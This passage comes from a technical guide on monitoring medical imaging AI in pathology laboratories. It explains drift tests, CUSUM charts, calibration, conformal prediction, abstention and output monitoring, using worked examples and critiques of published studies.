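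A long window gives steadier results but reacts slowly. The day after a scanner update, a 30-day window contains one day of changed slides and 29 days of old ones. *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (Merkow, Dorfner and colleagues, 2024) tried windows of 15, 30 and 45 days on chest radiographs. The longer windows made the measurement less uncertain but delayed the alarm and smoothed out brief changes. *CheXstray* (Soin, Merkow and colleagues, 2022), an earlier radiology study, skipped any 30-day window with fewer than 150 examinations because small samples gave erratic results. A hospital that reports 1,000 prostate biopsies a year gets about 80 in 30 days, so it would need nearly two months to collect 150.

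Counting image patches instead of patients doesn't solve this problem, because patches from the same slide are very alike. In *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*, Ebbert and Della Corte (2025) used foundation model embeddings to predict which of nine prostate biopsy slides each patch came from. The predictions were correct for 81–90% of patches, depending on the model, compared with 11% by chance. Two hundred patches from one slide therefore give far less information about the laboratory's current slides than one patch from each of 200 patients.

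The reference set should cover ordinary variation, including several stain batches. If it covers only one batch, every new batch may set off an alarm. Always comparing with the previous month would avoid this but miss slow changes. If the stain fades by 1% a month, each month's slides look much like the previous month's, but after a year they are 11% paler.

The fault may also already be present in the reference period. Suppose the scanner was slightly out of focus throughout, causing the model to miss small cancers. The monitor would treat the blur as normal, raise no alarm while the misses continued, and raise one when an engineer repaired the focus. More sensitive statistics would not help. The laboratory has to check a sample of diagnoses from the reference period, or also compare its slides with those from the original validation.

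### Three tests for a difference between two groups

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares one feature at a time, for example how blue each slide is. For every value x, calculate F_ref(x), the share of reference slides at or below x, and F_new(x), the same share for the new slides. The result is the widest gap between them:

D = max |F_ref(x) − F_new(x)|

Suppose 50% of the reference slides have a blueness of 0.6 or less but only 35% of the new ones do, and the gap is no wider at any other value. D, the largest gap, is then 0.15. If nothing has changed, D exceeds 1.36 × √((n + m) / nm) about 5% of the time, where n and m are the numbers of slides in the two groups. This limit is 0.19 for 100 slides in each group and 0.11 for 300, so a gap of 0.15 triggers an alarm with 300 slides in each group but not with 100. With 30,000 in each, a month's work for a laboratory that scans 1,000 a day, the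 limit is 0.011, and differences too small to matter will trigger alarms.

If an embedding has 768 features, testing each one at the 5% level would give about 38 false alarms every time. Dividing the 5% by 768 (a Bonferroni correction) removes most of these false alarms but makes each test less sensitive. Separate tests also miss new combinations of features. For example, the laboratory could start to receive slides with crowded but pale nuclei, and an equal number with sparse but very blue nuclei, without any change in the overall distribution of either crowding or blueness.

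Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all the features together. It uses a similarity score for any two slides a and b:

k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2σ²)

Here ‖a − b‖ is the distance between the two embeddings, and σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Identical slides score 1 and very different ones score nearly 0. The monitor averages the score over pairs of reference slides, over pairs of new slides, and over mixed pairs with one of each:

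MMD² = mean k(ref, ref′) + mean k(new, new′) − 2 × mean k(ref, new)

If these averages are 0.60, 0.62 and 0.55, MMD² is 0.12. Without a change, the mixed pairs would be about as similar as the others and MMD² would be close to zero. To estimate how large it can get by chance, the monitor pools all the slides, splits them at random into two groups and recalculates, perhaps 1,000 times. It raises an alarm if the real value is higher than 95% of the shuffled ones. Almost no slides count as similar if σ is tiny and almost all do if it is huge, so analysts often set it to the median distance between slides.

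A classifier two-sample test uses machine learning to look for a difference:

1. Label the reference slides "old" and an equal number of recent slides "new".
2. Train a simple classifier to tell them apart, using half of the patients.
3. Test it on the other half. All slides from one patient must stay in the same half, or the classifier can score well by recognising patients.
4. Compare its accuracy with 50%, the expected result if the groups are alike. The standard deviation of that result is √(0.25 / n) for n independent test slides. With 200 slides it is 3.5 percentage points, so an accuracy above about 56% would trigger an alarm at the 5% level.

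The classifier also helps with the investigation, since staff can look at the slides it labels "new" most confidently and see what they have in common.

However, a measure of how easily a classifier separates two groups of slides can be a poor guide to how much the difference between them harms a model's performance. The proxy A-distance converts the classifier's error rate e into a distance, 2(1 − 2e), which is 0 for guessing and 2 for perfect separation. *Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection* (Aubreville, 2021) used 200 breast cancer cases and four scanners to test software that finds dividing cells. The average F1 score, which is 1 when there are no misses or false detections, was 0.683 when the training and test images came from the same scanner. It fell to 0.325 when the training images came from a single other scanner. A measure derived from the proxy A-distance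 did not reflect this loss.

### Scanner and hospital signatures in pathology features

How easily these tests signal a change depends on the features they use. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) applied ten foundation models to 2,000 patches showing five cancers from five medical centres. With features from Phikon-v2, the most extreme case, a simple classifier identified the centre with 99.3% accuracy but the cancer type with only 83%. They also defined a robustness index, which looks at the 50 patches most similar to each patch and divides the number showing the same cancer by the number from the same centre. Only Virchow2 scored above 1, meaning that similar patches shared a cancer type more often than a centre.

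A later benchmark, PathoROB, covers 28 biological classes from 34 centres, according to *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026). PathoROB uses a different index that can't exceed 1, so its scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones. Ebbert and Della Corte cite scores between 0.463 and 0.877 for 20 models.

*A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, 2026) shows that the features of newer models still reveal which hospital a slide came from. On the public Camelyon slides, features from 20 pathology models identified the hospital with 91–100% balanced accuracy. A comparison model trained on ordinary photographs reached 91%, so a network can pick up the difference between hospitals without any pathology training.

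Hospitals differ in their patients as well as their equipment. To isolate the equipment, *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) used sections from one block containing 46 tissue types, prepared with 13 versions of the H&E stain and scanned on seven machines. Seven foundation models had to match a patch to its counterpart among 256 candidates from another scanner or stain. They succeeded 75–98% of the time across scanners but only 56–83% across stains. Stain may matter less than this suggests, because the differently stained sections were neighbouring slices that did not contain exactly the same cells. After fine-tuning to reduce the influence of both, the models succeeded at least 99% of the time across scanners and 88–93% across stains. The test used scanners and stains absent from the fine-tuning data, but the same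 patches of tissue.

These signatures can also affect diagnostic outputs. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) reports scanner bias, where a model's outputs for the same tissue vary with the scanner, and reduces it in models that predict a lung cancer mutation. A monitor that uses a sensitive embedding will probably raise an alarm whenever the laboratory replaces a scanner, even if the change does not harm diagnosis. A monitor that uses a fine-tuned embedding should raise fewer such alarms, but it could miss a scanner change that harms a diagnostic model whose features are less robust. A laboratory should therefore monitor the diagnostic model's own features if the vendor makes them available.

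### Adding up small changes with a CUSUM chart

The tests above treat each window separately, so a small change may fall just short of the limit day after day. A CUSUM chart adds up these small deviations. If xᵢ is the measurement on day i, such as the slides' average distance from the reference set, and μ is its normal average, the chart calculates:

Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − μ − k)

The cumulative sum S starts at zero and signals a change when it exceeds a limit h. Subtracting the allowance k each day keeps ordinary variation from accumulating, and analysts usually set k to half the size of the shift they want to detect. A second sum, with μ − xᵢ in place of xᵢ − μ, detects falls.

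In this example, the measurements are in standard deviations from normal, k is 0.5 and h is 4. The average rises by about 1 standard deviation from day 5.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | 0.3 | −0.8 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 1.9 |
| Sum S | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 3.7 | 5.1 |

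The chart signals on day 11, the seventh day of the change, although no single measurement reached 2.

The average run length is the mean number of measurements before a chart signals, counted here in days. With these settings and normally distributed measurements, a CUSUM chart that tracks both rises and falls has an average run length of about 168 days when nothing has changed and 8 days after a shift of one standard deviation. A simpler chart, which signals when one measurement is more than three standard deviations from normal, averages 370 days when nothing has changed and 44 days after the same shift. CUSUM detects this small shift much sooner, but with more false alarms. Raising h to 5 increases its average run lengths to about 465 and 10 days. CUSUM has no real advantage for a shift of three standard deviations, which the simpler chart detects in two days on average.

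These figures assume that each day is independent of the last. A stain batch that lasts two weeks violates this assumption, because a slightly dark batch shifts every day's measurements in the same direction and causes extra false alarms. Overlapping windows violate it even more, because 30-day windows that start one day apart share 29 days of slides.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues (2024), mostly at the US Food and Drug Administration, tested CUSUM on simulated streams of radiology images. In one simulation, a hospital received 100 CT images a day, of which 0–1% showed the body from the wrong direction in the first month and 3–5% in the second. A neural network converted each image into features, and the chart tracked the daily average similarity to the reference images. The three-standard-deviation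 chart flagged only one day, a week into the second month. CUSUM signalled two to four days after the change, depending on k. In a similar simulation, which mixed other kinds of scan into a stream of chest radiographs, CUSUM took one or two days.

CUSUM gave no false alarms in these two simulations, but each had only a month without a change. A chart that gives a false alarm every 168 days on average would have a more than 80% chance of giving none in 30 days. The CT network had also been trained on examples of the wrong views, and an alternative trained without such labels detected only 1.4% of those images. A wrong CT view is also a much larger anomaly than a pale stain. When Zamzmi and colleagues tested a subtler change, adding children's radiographs to a stream of adult ones, CUSUM gave several false alarms before the change occurred.

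### CheXstray and MMC+

CheXstray and its successor MMC+ are radiology systems that combine metadata, image features and model outputs into one number. Both use a 30-day window that moves forward by a day at a time. For each component, they measure the distance d between the window and the reference set, subtract the average m for ordinary windows, and divide by the standard deviation s. They then take a weighted sum:

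Score = Σ w × (d − m) / s

If the metadata, images and outputs are 15, 12 and 9 standard deviations from normal and have equal weight, the score is 12.

Soin and colleagues tested CheXstray by introducing faults into a public collection of chest radiographs. CheXstray's score falls as the data change, whereas the MMC+ score rises. When they added side views, which the model had not been trained on, the model's AUC fell from above 0.9 to about 0.85 and the score fell to about −4. When only side views remained, the AUC was about 0.75 and the score about −8. In another test, they replaced ordinary images with ones that the model tended to get wrong, and the score again fell with the AUC. This last result is weaker than it looks because they chose the images by the model's outputs, which are part of the score, and had set the score's weights using the same kind of hard example.

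Merkow and colleagues gave MMC+ a harder test, using real data from 90,581 chest radiograph studies at one Boston hospital between July 2019 and June 2021. They replaced CheXstray's Kolmogorov-Smirnov and similar statistics with direct measures of distance, and its custom image network with a general medical foundation model. They also repeatedly sampled the reference set to estimate the uncertainty of each score. For comparison, they ran conventional significance tests, including the MMD test that Kore and colleagues used in earlier radiology work. These tests repeatedly crossed their alarm limits when little had changed, as we would expect with large samples. Several members of the group work for Microsoft and have a patent application on this type of monitoring.

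They set the alarm limit at 10 before looking for drift. By Cantelli's inequality, any quantity with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 has a probability of at most p of exceeding √((1 − p) / p). For p = 1%, this threshold is 9.95. The bound is very conservative, since a normally distributed score would exceed 2.3 only 1% of the time, and a limit of 10 could miss moderate shifts.

The pandemic was a very large shift, with portable radiographs rising from 28% of images in the reference period to 51% afterwards. No window before Massachusetts declared a state of emergency on 10 March 2020 crossed the limit, and judging by the counts, the first alarm came about 27 days later. The 713 windows overlapped so much that they amount to a test on one event. Metadata helped explain part of the change. The share of images taken from front to back, which makes the heart look larger, rose from under 20% to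 over 40% by mid-2020, and the model got worse at detecting enlarged hearts.

Merkow and colleagues also show how to recalibrate the monitor once the data have stabilised. When they used October to December 2020 as a new reference set, the score returned to normal. However, the model still detected enlarged hearts poorly in those months, so the new reference set included the fault and the monitor no longer signalled it. They recommend an audit and any necessary repairs before recalibration, but in this demonstration they changed only the monitor.

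### Large harmless shifts and small hidden ones

A scanner that makes slides bluer is harmless if the model's score doesn't depend on blueness. If the score is a weighted sum of features, a shift δ in the features changes it by w · δ, where w is the list of weights. Making every slide three standard deviations bluer would trigger any of the tests above, but it wouldn't change the scores if the weight for blueness is zero.

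In the Boston radiology data, some alarms coincided with harmful changes and others with harmless ones. Merkow and colleagues measured how often the AUC for each finding stayed within three standard deviations of its reference average. For enlarged hearts, it did so in 71% of windows without an alarm and 5% of windows with one. For lung opacity, the share fell from 83% to 10%, but because the model had become better at detecting this finding. For collapsed lung, it was 100% in both cases. An alarm was therefore a reason to check accuracy, not evidence of a decline. Accuracy could also change without an alarm, since the AUC for enlarged hearts was outside its normal range in 29% of windows without one. In CheXstray's test with children's radiographs, the score fell much further than the AUC. Soin and colleagues still considered the alarm appropriate, because regulators don't usually clear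 such models for children.

Averages can also hide a change in a small group. Suppose a rare tumour accounts for 10 of the 1,000 slides in a window, and a new fixative shifts one of its features by three standard deviations. The overall average moves by only 0.03 standard deviations, about as much as it would by chance. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov gap can grow by at most 0.01, well below the limit of 0.06 for two groups of 1,000. In a monitor that tracked only those 10 slides, the average would move by more than nine times its standard error.

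Grisi and colleagues found a similar problem when comparing foundation models. They compared how close each patch was to the same kind of tissue from another hospital and to different tissue from the same hospital. Virchow2 and CONCH had the same median result, but the different tissue from the same hospital was at least as close in 13% of patches for Virchow2 and 22.5% for CONCH.

One remedy is to monitor scanners, specimen types and clinics separately. In Boston, radiographs from the emergency department showed a lasting change, while those from an outpatient operating room became scarce, stopped for 50 days and then returned to normal. Separate monitoring works only for groups the laboratory has defined, and each group adds false alarms. If 40 independent CUSUM charts each gave a false alarm every 168 days on average, staff would have to investigate a false alarm about every four days.

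## Flagging individual predictions that should not be trusted

A model's score can help identify wrong predictions on slides that have passed every image check. On tissue similar to its training data, a model is usually right more often when its cancer score is 0.98 than when it is 0.55. But a score of 0.98 doesn't mean a 98% chance of cancer, and on unfamiliar tissue it may be a poor guide to whether the prediction is correct.

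### Why a high score is not a probability

A model is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. According to *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), a paper on a general medical AI model, predictions made with about 80% confidence should be correct about 80% of the time. Neural networks are often poorly calibrated because training keeps rewarding more extreme scores even after the network labels almost every training slide correctly. *Breaking Barriers in Thyroid Cytopathology* warns that networks that read cell samples can be highly confident without being accurate.

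A two-class network typically converts its raw output, z, into a score with the formula 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), so a z of 4 gives 0.98. If the scores are too extreme, the developer can divide every z by a constant chosen on slides with known diagnoses. Dividing by 2 turns 0.98 into 0.88. This method, called temperature scaling, can correct the scores on average, but it leaves the slides in the same order. A benign slide and a cancer that both scored 0.98 would now both score 0.88.

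The correction also depends on the share of patients with the disease. If a score of 0.80 means an 80% chance of cancer in a laboratory where 76% of biopsies are malignant, the same score means a 61% chance in a laboratory where 55% are malignant. This is true even if malignant slides look the same in both laboratories and benign slides do too.

Unfamiliar tissue causes a worse problem. The raw output is usually a weighted sum of the slide's features, so it measures how far the slide lies beyond the boundary between benign and cancer, not how similar it is to anything in the training set. If a typical cancer has a raw output of 4, tissue from another organ might have a raw output of 8, which gives a score of 0.9997. The model would then be more confident about tissue absent from its training set than about ordinary cancers. *High-sensitivity pan-cancer AI assessment of lymph node metastasis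 via uncertainty quantification* (Wang, Chen and colleagues) describes such "overconfident errors" on rare tumour variants as a cause of missed metastases.

### Conformal prediction, step by step

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible labels and limits how often the set leaves out the correct label. It can be added to any model that outputs a score.

1. **Calibration cases.** Set aside slides with known diagnoses that the model did not train on.
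2. **Nonconformity score.** For each one, calculate how strange it looks for its label. A common choice is 1 minus the model's score for that label, so a cancer with a cancer score of 0.9 has a nonconformity of 0.1.
3. **p-value for each label.** Give the new slide each label in turn. Count the calibration slides with that label that are at least as strange as the new one, add 1, and divide by the number of calibration slides with that label plus 1.
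4. **Prediction set.** Keep every label whose p-value is above the chosen error rate.

The p-value works because it is based on ranks. If a new slide is a cancer and differs from nine calibration cancers only by chance, each of the ten is equally likely to be the strangest. The new slide therefore has a 1 in 10 chance of being the strangest, which would give it a p-value of 0.1 for "cancer". A rule that drops the "cancer" label only when the p-value is 0.1 or less will wrongly drop it for at most 10% of cancers.

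Suppose the nine cancer slides in the calibration set have cancer scores of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.30. Nine benign slides have scores of 0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.20, 0.35 and 0.60.

| Cancer score of new slide | p-value for cancer | p-value for benign | Set at 10% error rate | Set at 20% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.6 | 0.1 | cancer | cancer |
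| 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.2 | cancer or benign | empty |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.7 | benign | benign |

For the slide that scores 0.50, only one cancer slide in the calibration set scored 0.50 or lower, so the p-value for cancer is (1 + 1) / 10 = 0.2. Only one benign calibration slide scored 0.50 or higher, so the p-value for benign is also 0.2.

If the set of predicted labels contains only one, the laboratory can treat it like any ordinary AI output. If it contains two, the software can't rule out either diagnosis, so it should abstain, and a pathologist should read the slide and perhaps order an extra stain. If the set is empty, neither diagnosis fits, and staff should check the scan and the specimen label before a pathologist reads the slide without the AI output.

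An empty set isn't always a sign of strange tissue. With two possible labels and a single score, slides with scores near the middle get both labels when the permitted error rate is low and neither when it is high. This is why the slide at 0.50 got two labels at one error rate and an empty set at the other. Strange tissue can also get a single label, as a piece of colon with a cancer score of 0.98 would at both rates. Empty sets are more informative when the nonconformity score measures distance from the calibration slides.

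### When the guarantee holds

The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that the new case and the calibration cases were equally likely to arrive in any order. A new scanner breaks this assumption. If it lowered every score by 0.25, as in the earlier example of a perfect AUC with missed cancers, six of the nine calibration cancers above would lose the label "cancer" at the 20% error rate, compared with one before the change.

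Calibrating each label separately, as in the example, protects against a pure prevalence shift, because the method compares cancers only with cancers. It also prevents errors from concentrating in one group. If a laboratory pooled all its calibration slides and only 5% of its cases were cancers, it could miss every cancer and still meet a 5% error rate.

A prediction set can't contain the correct label if the model doesn't have that label. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis*, tested this with TRUECAM, a system that adds conformal prediction to models that distinguish two types of lung cancer. When they mixed in an equal number of slides outside the models' scope, the share of sets containing the correct label was 0.477, almost exactly half the target of 0.95, as expected when the models have no correct label for half the slides.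 Screening out unfamiliar slides first raised the share to 0.931, but catching 98% of them meant also rejecting 13.1% of the valid slides.

Even when exchangeability holds, the error rate among single labels can exceed the permitted rate. Suppose the permitted rate is 10%, and 60 of 100 slides get a single label and the other 40 get both labels. A set with both labels can't be wrong, so all ten permitted errors could fall among the 60, a rate of 17%. In one dataset, TRUECAM's core model was wrong for 1.9% of the patients who got a single label, although the permitted rate was 1%. A laboratory that acts only on single labels should measure the error rate among them directly.

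### The Swedish prostate study

Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022) reported an early pathology test in *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*. They trained the model on 6,951 prostate biopsies from a Swedish screening trial and used another 837 from the trial for calibration. They tested the system on 3,059 other biopsies. The table shows its results for detecting cancer at a stated confidence of 99.9%.

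| | Ordinary biopsies (794) | Atypical tissue (179) |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by the model alone | 14 (2%) | 44 (25%) |
| Errors with conformal prediction | 1 (0.1%) | 3 (2%) |
| Flagged for a pathologist | 175 (22%) | 143 (80%) |
| Correct single label | 618 (78%) | 33 (18%) |

The ordinary biopsies came from the same laboratory and scanners as the training slides. On these biopsies, the model alone missed ten cancers and raised four false alarms. With conformal prediction, it made only one error, a missed cancer. Olsson and colleagues compare this 0.1% error rate with a published rate of 2% for pathologists. The comparison favours the system, because pathologists have to diagnose the difficult slides too.

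The atypical set contained rare cancers and benign tissue that resembles cancer. The system gave both labels to all the benign look-alikes except two samples of Cowper's glands, normal glands near the prostate, which it called cancer. So the method prevented most errors on these look-alikes by giving no answer. It produced no empty sets for any of the 179 biopsies, although Olsson and colleagues describe an empty set as typical of a slide very different from the training data.

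The stated confidence of 99.9% is hard to justify with so few calibration slides. Olsson and colleagues calibrated each label separately, with 471 benign slides and 366 cancers, so the standard p-value can't fall below 1/472 (0.0021) for benign or 1/367 (0.0027) for cancer. Excluding a label requires a p-value of 0.001, so under the standard formula every biopsy would have got both labels. Even with all 837 slides pooled, the minimum would be 1/838 (0.0012), which is still too high.

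The study got single labels because its p-value, as described, is the share of calibration slides that are stranger than the new one, without adding 1, so it can be zero. In effect, the system excluded "cancer" whenever a slide looked stranger than all 366 calibration cancers. For a real cancer, the chance of that is up to 1 in 367, or 0.27%, so the method supports a confidence of about 99.7%. The study observed one error in 354 cancers, or 0.28%. A laboratory that wanted true 99.9% confidence for each label would need at least 999 calibration slides with that label.

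### Did the shift test need diagnoses?

Olsson and colleagues also used the method to detect shifts. They scanned 449 slides on two makes of scanner, trained the model on images from one make and tested it on images from the other. The error rate exceeded the permitted rate, and a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test needed 49 biopsies to detect the difference. The test needed 10 biopsies when both the laboratory and the scanner were new, and 12 for a Norwegian hospital where different pathologists had also made the diagnoses. They estimated these numbers by repeatedly drawing random samples, so a real laboratory might need more or fewer.

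The paper does not make clear whether this test needs diagnoses. If it doesn't, a laboratory could run it within days of installing a scanner. The paper says only that the test compared the distribution of "the predictions" with that in the calibration set. These could be the model's scores, which need no diagnoses, or the p-values for the correct labels, which do. The plots that showed excess errors required diagnoses, because they count how often the prediction set left out the correct label.

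The difference affects how to interpret the small sample sizes. The calibration set was 56% benign, but the two outside test sets were 33% and 71% benign. If the test used only scores, it might have detected the different mix of patients. One result suggests that it used diagnoses. The 449 slides were only 20% benign, yet they passed the test when the training and test images came from the same scanner. They should have failed a comparison of scores alone, unless the calibration slides for that experiment had a similar mix. A laboratory should therefore plan to have pathologists diagnose a few dozen cases after a change of scanner, ideally before they see the AI output.

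### Separating ignorance from ambiguity

A model's prediction may be uncertain because it was trained on too few similar slides, or because the slide is ambiguous even to experts. More training slides would help with the first problem but not the second.

*Enhancing the Reliability of Medical AI through Expert-guided Uncertainty Modeling* (2026) estimates the two separately. It trains an ensemble of models, each from a different random start, on the correct labels. The models tend to agree where the training data included enough examples, so disagreement suggests that it included too few. It then trains a second ensemble on "soft" labels that reflect the experts' annotations. For example, if three of five pathologists called a slide cancer, its soft label could be 0.6.

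Two pathology studies suggest that such estimates are useful. In *Enhancing liver fibrosis measurement*, an ensemble outlined collagen on liver biopsies. Its accuracy fell on slides from a hospital with very different staining, but its uncertainty maps still helped show where the outlines were unreliable. An abstract in the Digital Pathology Association's 2026 programme describes PA-D, a research tool for skin biopsies that returns conformal sets. In 407 cases with a consensus among pathologists, PA-D's first choice was right 74.3% of the time, and the set contained the consensus label 89.8% of the time. In 56 cases where pathologists split three to two, the set also contained 64.3% of the minority's labels.

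Olsson and colleagues found something similar for prostate cancer grades. At 67% confidence, their prediction sets contained 65% of the individual grades that 23 specialists had given to 87 biopsies. A set with two grades may therefore describe the case more accurately than a single grade, although the clinician still has to choose a treatment.

### Abstention in newer pathology models

Conformal prediction doesn't make a model more accurate. A poor model can meet the same error rate by returning both labels for most slides, so practical gains have to come from better scores.

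To address the overconfidence described earlier, TRUECAM modifies the network so that slides that look very different stay far apart in its feature space and its uncertainty grows with distance from the training slides. Zhang and colleagues compared it with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs a network many times with random parts switched off and measures how much the answers vary. TRUECAM's network ran five times faster, and at a 5% error rate it gave a single label to 31.4% more of the small image tiles. TRUECAM also discards tiles that could belong to either cancer, such as inflamed normal lung.

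At the same error rate, TRUECAM abstained on about 15 patients and reduced the number of misclassified patients from 14 to fewer than four. Some of this improvement came from the changes to the network and tiles rather than from abstention. Zhang and colleagues did not test how pathologists would handle the cases on which TRUECAM abstained.

Wang and colleagues built UPATHLN to find metastases in lymph nodes, and tested it on 26,229 nodes from cancers of 14 organs. It uses a separate uncertainty estimate to select the negative results that a pathologist must review. According to the Digital Pathology Podcast, the score alone missed 60 metastases, and the uncertainty estimate flagged all 60. Pathologists would have had to review 73.2% fewer negative nodes. This is a strong result for triage, but a system that fails to flag up to 5% of such misses could still have flagged all 60.

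### Checking a closed model against other models

All these methods need at least a score, and several need access to the network, but a hospital that uses a commercial product may receive only a flag. The main methods for this situation come from radiology.

One approach is to run the product on several altered copies of the same image. *Improving Calibration of Black-Box Radiology AI Using Test-Time Augmentation* (2026) changes the geometry and acquisition settings of a CT scan, runs the same closed model on each copy and uses the results to correct the model's confidence. An answer that reverses after a slight rotation is fragile. The method needs no training data, but it can't reveal an error that the model makes on every copy.

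The alternative is to compare the model's prediction with those of other models. In a radiology study, *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) trained five networks on 18,370 public head CT scans to detect bleeding in the brain. For each of 2,919 other scans, they then counted how many of the five agreed with a closed commercial product.

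| | Product correct | Product wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five agreed with the product | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 |

Fang and colleagues report that all five networks agreed with the product's error on 138 scans, or 4% of all scans. A monitor is better judged against the product's 592 errors, and all five networks agreed with 23% of those. If each network had been wrong on a random 20% of scans, all five would have agreed with only about one error in 3,000. The networks tended to fail on the same kinds of scan as the product, mostly those with very subtle bleeds or with features that resemble blood, such as calcification or a tumour. Their counts imply that the product missed 532 of the 1,315 bleeds, and that all five networks agreed with 117 of those misses. Unanimous agreement on a missed bleed could be worse than having no monitor, because it gives the radiologist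 a reason to stop looking.

The value of a disagreement depends on how common the disease is. Fang and colleagues flagged a negative result only if all five networks disagreed with it, and assumed that radiologists would correct every flagged error. When 30% of patients had a bleed, reviewing the flagged cases improved accuracy on negative results by 3.4%, with a false-alarm rate of 1.1%. When 5% did, the gain was 0.41% and the false-alarm rate was 1.4%. Flags on positive results remained worthwhile at every prevalence they tested.

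Stanford Medicine says the laboratory behind the monitor hopes it will be adapted to other diagnostic tasks. A pathology version would need thousands of labelled slides, since the benefit of extra training scans levelled off only after about 10,000. It would also need networks that fail on different slides from the product. That may be difficult if the networks and the product use similar foundation models, whose features often carry the same scanner and stain signatures.

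### Errors avoided and cases returned

A laboratory can reduce errors by accepting more abstentions, but the number of extra reviews needed to avoid each error depends on the cases. In the Swedish study, returning 175 ordinary biopsies to the pathologist avoided 13 errors, or one error for about every 13 reviews. For atypical tissue, 143 reviews avoided 41 errors, or one for every three to four reviews. Both figures hold only if the pathologist gets every returned case right, which is optimistic for tissue chosen because it is hard to diagnose.

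Stricter settings usually reduce errors but leave more predictions ambiguous. When Olsson and colleagues raised the confidence for cancer grades from 67% to 80%, wrong grades among 354 cancers fell from 98 to 62, but prediction sets with several grades rose from 72 to 153. A laboratory can use a risk-coverage curve, which plots the error rate against the share of cases answered, to help choose a setting. It can also choose different error rates for different labels, such as a lower rate for missed cancers than for false alarms.

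A model can be of little help on the cases it is most uncertain about. *Robust multicentre detection and classification of colorectal liver metastases on CT*, a radiology study, reports a balanced accuracy of 0.85 after excluding the most uncertain 20% of patients. Among the excluded patients it was 0.51, about the same as guessing. Returning such cases to a person therefore loses almost nothing, but they are likely to take longer than average to read. If the model abstains on 20% of cases, people will probably still have to do more than 20% of the original reading work, measured in time.

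Counting slides instead of patients can also overstate how much work the system saves. If it flags 22% of slides, and flags are independent, a patient with six slides has a 77% chance of having at least one flagged. A pathologist would have to open about three-quarters of such cases. Flags probably cluster in the same patients, which would lower this share, but Olsson and colleagues reported their results by biopsy, not by patient.

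## Detecting change in the model's outputs over time

If the software used to flag 36% of biopsies and now flags 50%, something has changed, even if every flag looks reasonable by itself. A laboratory can detect such a change by storing the model's outputs and comparing recent ones with those from the reference period. Output monitoring doesn't require diagnoses or access to the model's features, so it works with almost any commercial product. However, a faulty scanner and a rise in cancer can change the outputs in the same way.

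### What to count

The simplest measure is the share of cases that the software flags. In the English prostate study, it flagged 274 of 336 cases, or 82%. That hospital reports about 80 prostate biopsies a month, so the monthly share would vary between about 73% and 90% by chance alone. A lasting fall to 75% could go unnoticed for months if staff looked at each month separately.

Scores can show a change earlier than flags, because they can shift considerably before many of them cross the threshold. If the product returns scores as well as flags, a laboratory can use a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to compare recent scores with those from the reference set, as it would for an image feature.

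For software that proposes grades, the laboratory can track how often each grade appears. A scanner change could turn many Grade Group 1 results into Grade Group 2 without altering the flagged share. A chi-squared test compares the observed and expected counts by adding up (observed − expected)² / expected over the grades. If a laboratory expects 80, 60, 30, 15 and 15 cancers in the five groups and sees 60, 72, 36, 16 and 16, the total is 8.7. This is just below the 5% limit of 9.5, although the number in Grade Group 1 has fallen by a quarter. The same proportions in 400 cancers would give 17.5 and trigger an alarm, but the English hospital would need about six months to collect that many.

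The laboratory should also count the slides for which the software abstains or returns no result. A sudden rise may mean that a scanner update has changed the file format. Failures can also distort the other measures. If the software starts to time out on large slides, and large slides contain cancer more often, the share of slides it flags will fall even though the model hasn't changed.

All these measures can stay steady while accuracy falls. If 20 cancers drop below the threshold in the same month that 20 benign cases rise above it, the share of cases flagged stays the same.

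### How a scanner update can move the operating point

Suppose a model's raw outputs form a bell curve centred on 0 for benign cases and another centred on 2 for cancers, each with a standard deviation of 1. The software flags any case with an output above 1. A scanner update then makes the images sharper, which raises every output by 0.5. The table compares the effect of this update with that of a change in the patients.

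| | Share with cancer | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 30% | 0.92 | 84% | 84% | 36% |
| After the scanner update | 30% | 0.92 | 93% | 69% | 50% |
| More cancer, same scanner | 49% | 0.92 | 84% | 84% | 50% |

The software now flags 31% of benign cases instead of 16%, but the AUC is unchanged. The AUC was also unchanged in the earlier example of a scanner that lowered every score, where the software missed more cancers.

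A laboratory that saw only the flagged share could not tell the last two rows apart. The full distribution of outputs helps a little. The share of outputs below −1 falls from 11% to 5% after the scanner update, but only to 8% if there is more cancer. A laboratory would need several hundred cases to see this difference reliably, and a real update may not move every output by the same amount.

### A CUSUM chart that allows for case mix

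The flagged share also changes when a clinic with sicker patients starts to send more biopsies. Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000), in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*, dealt with a similar problem in heart surgery, where the death rate depends on how ill the patients are beforehand. Their chart compares each result with the chance expected for that patient. It works like a plain CUSUM chart, except that after each case it adds:

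weight = y ln R − ln(1 − p + Rp)

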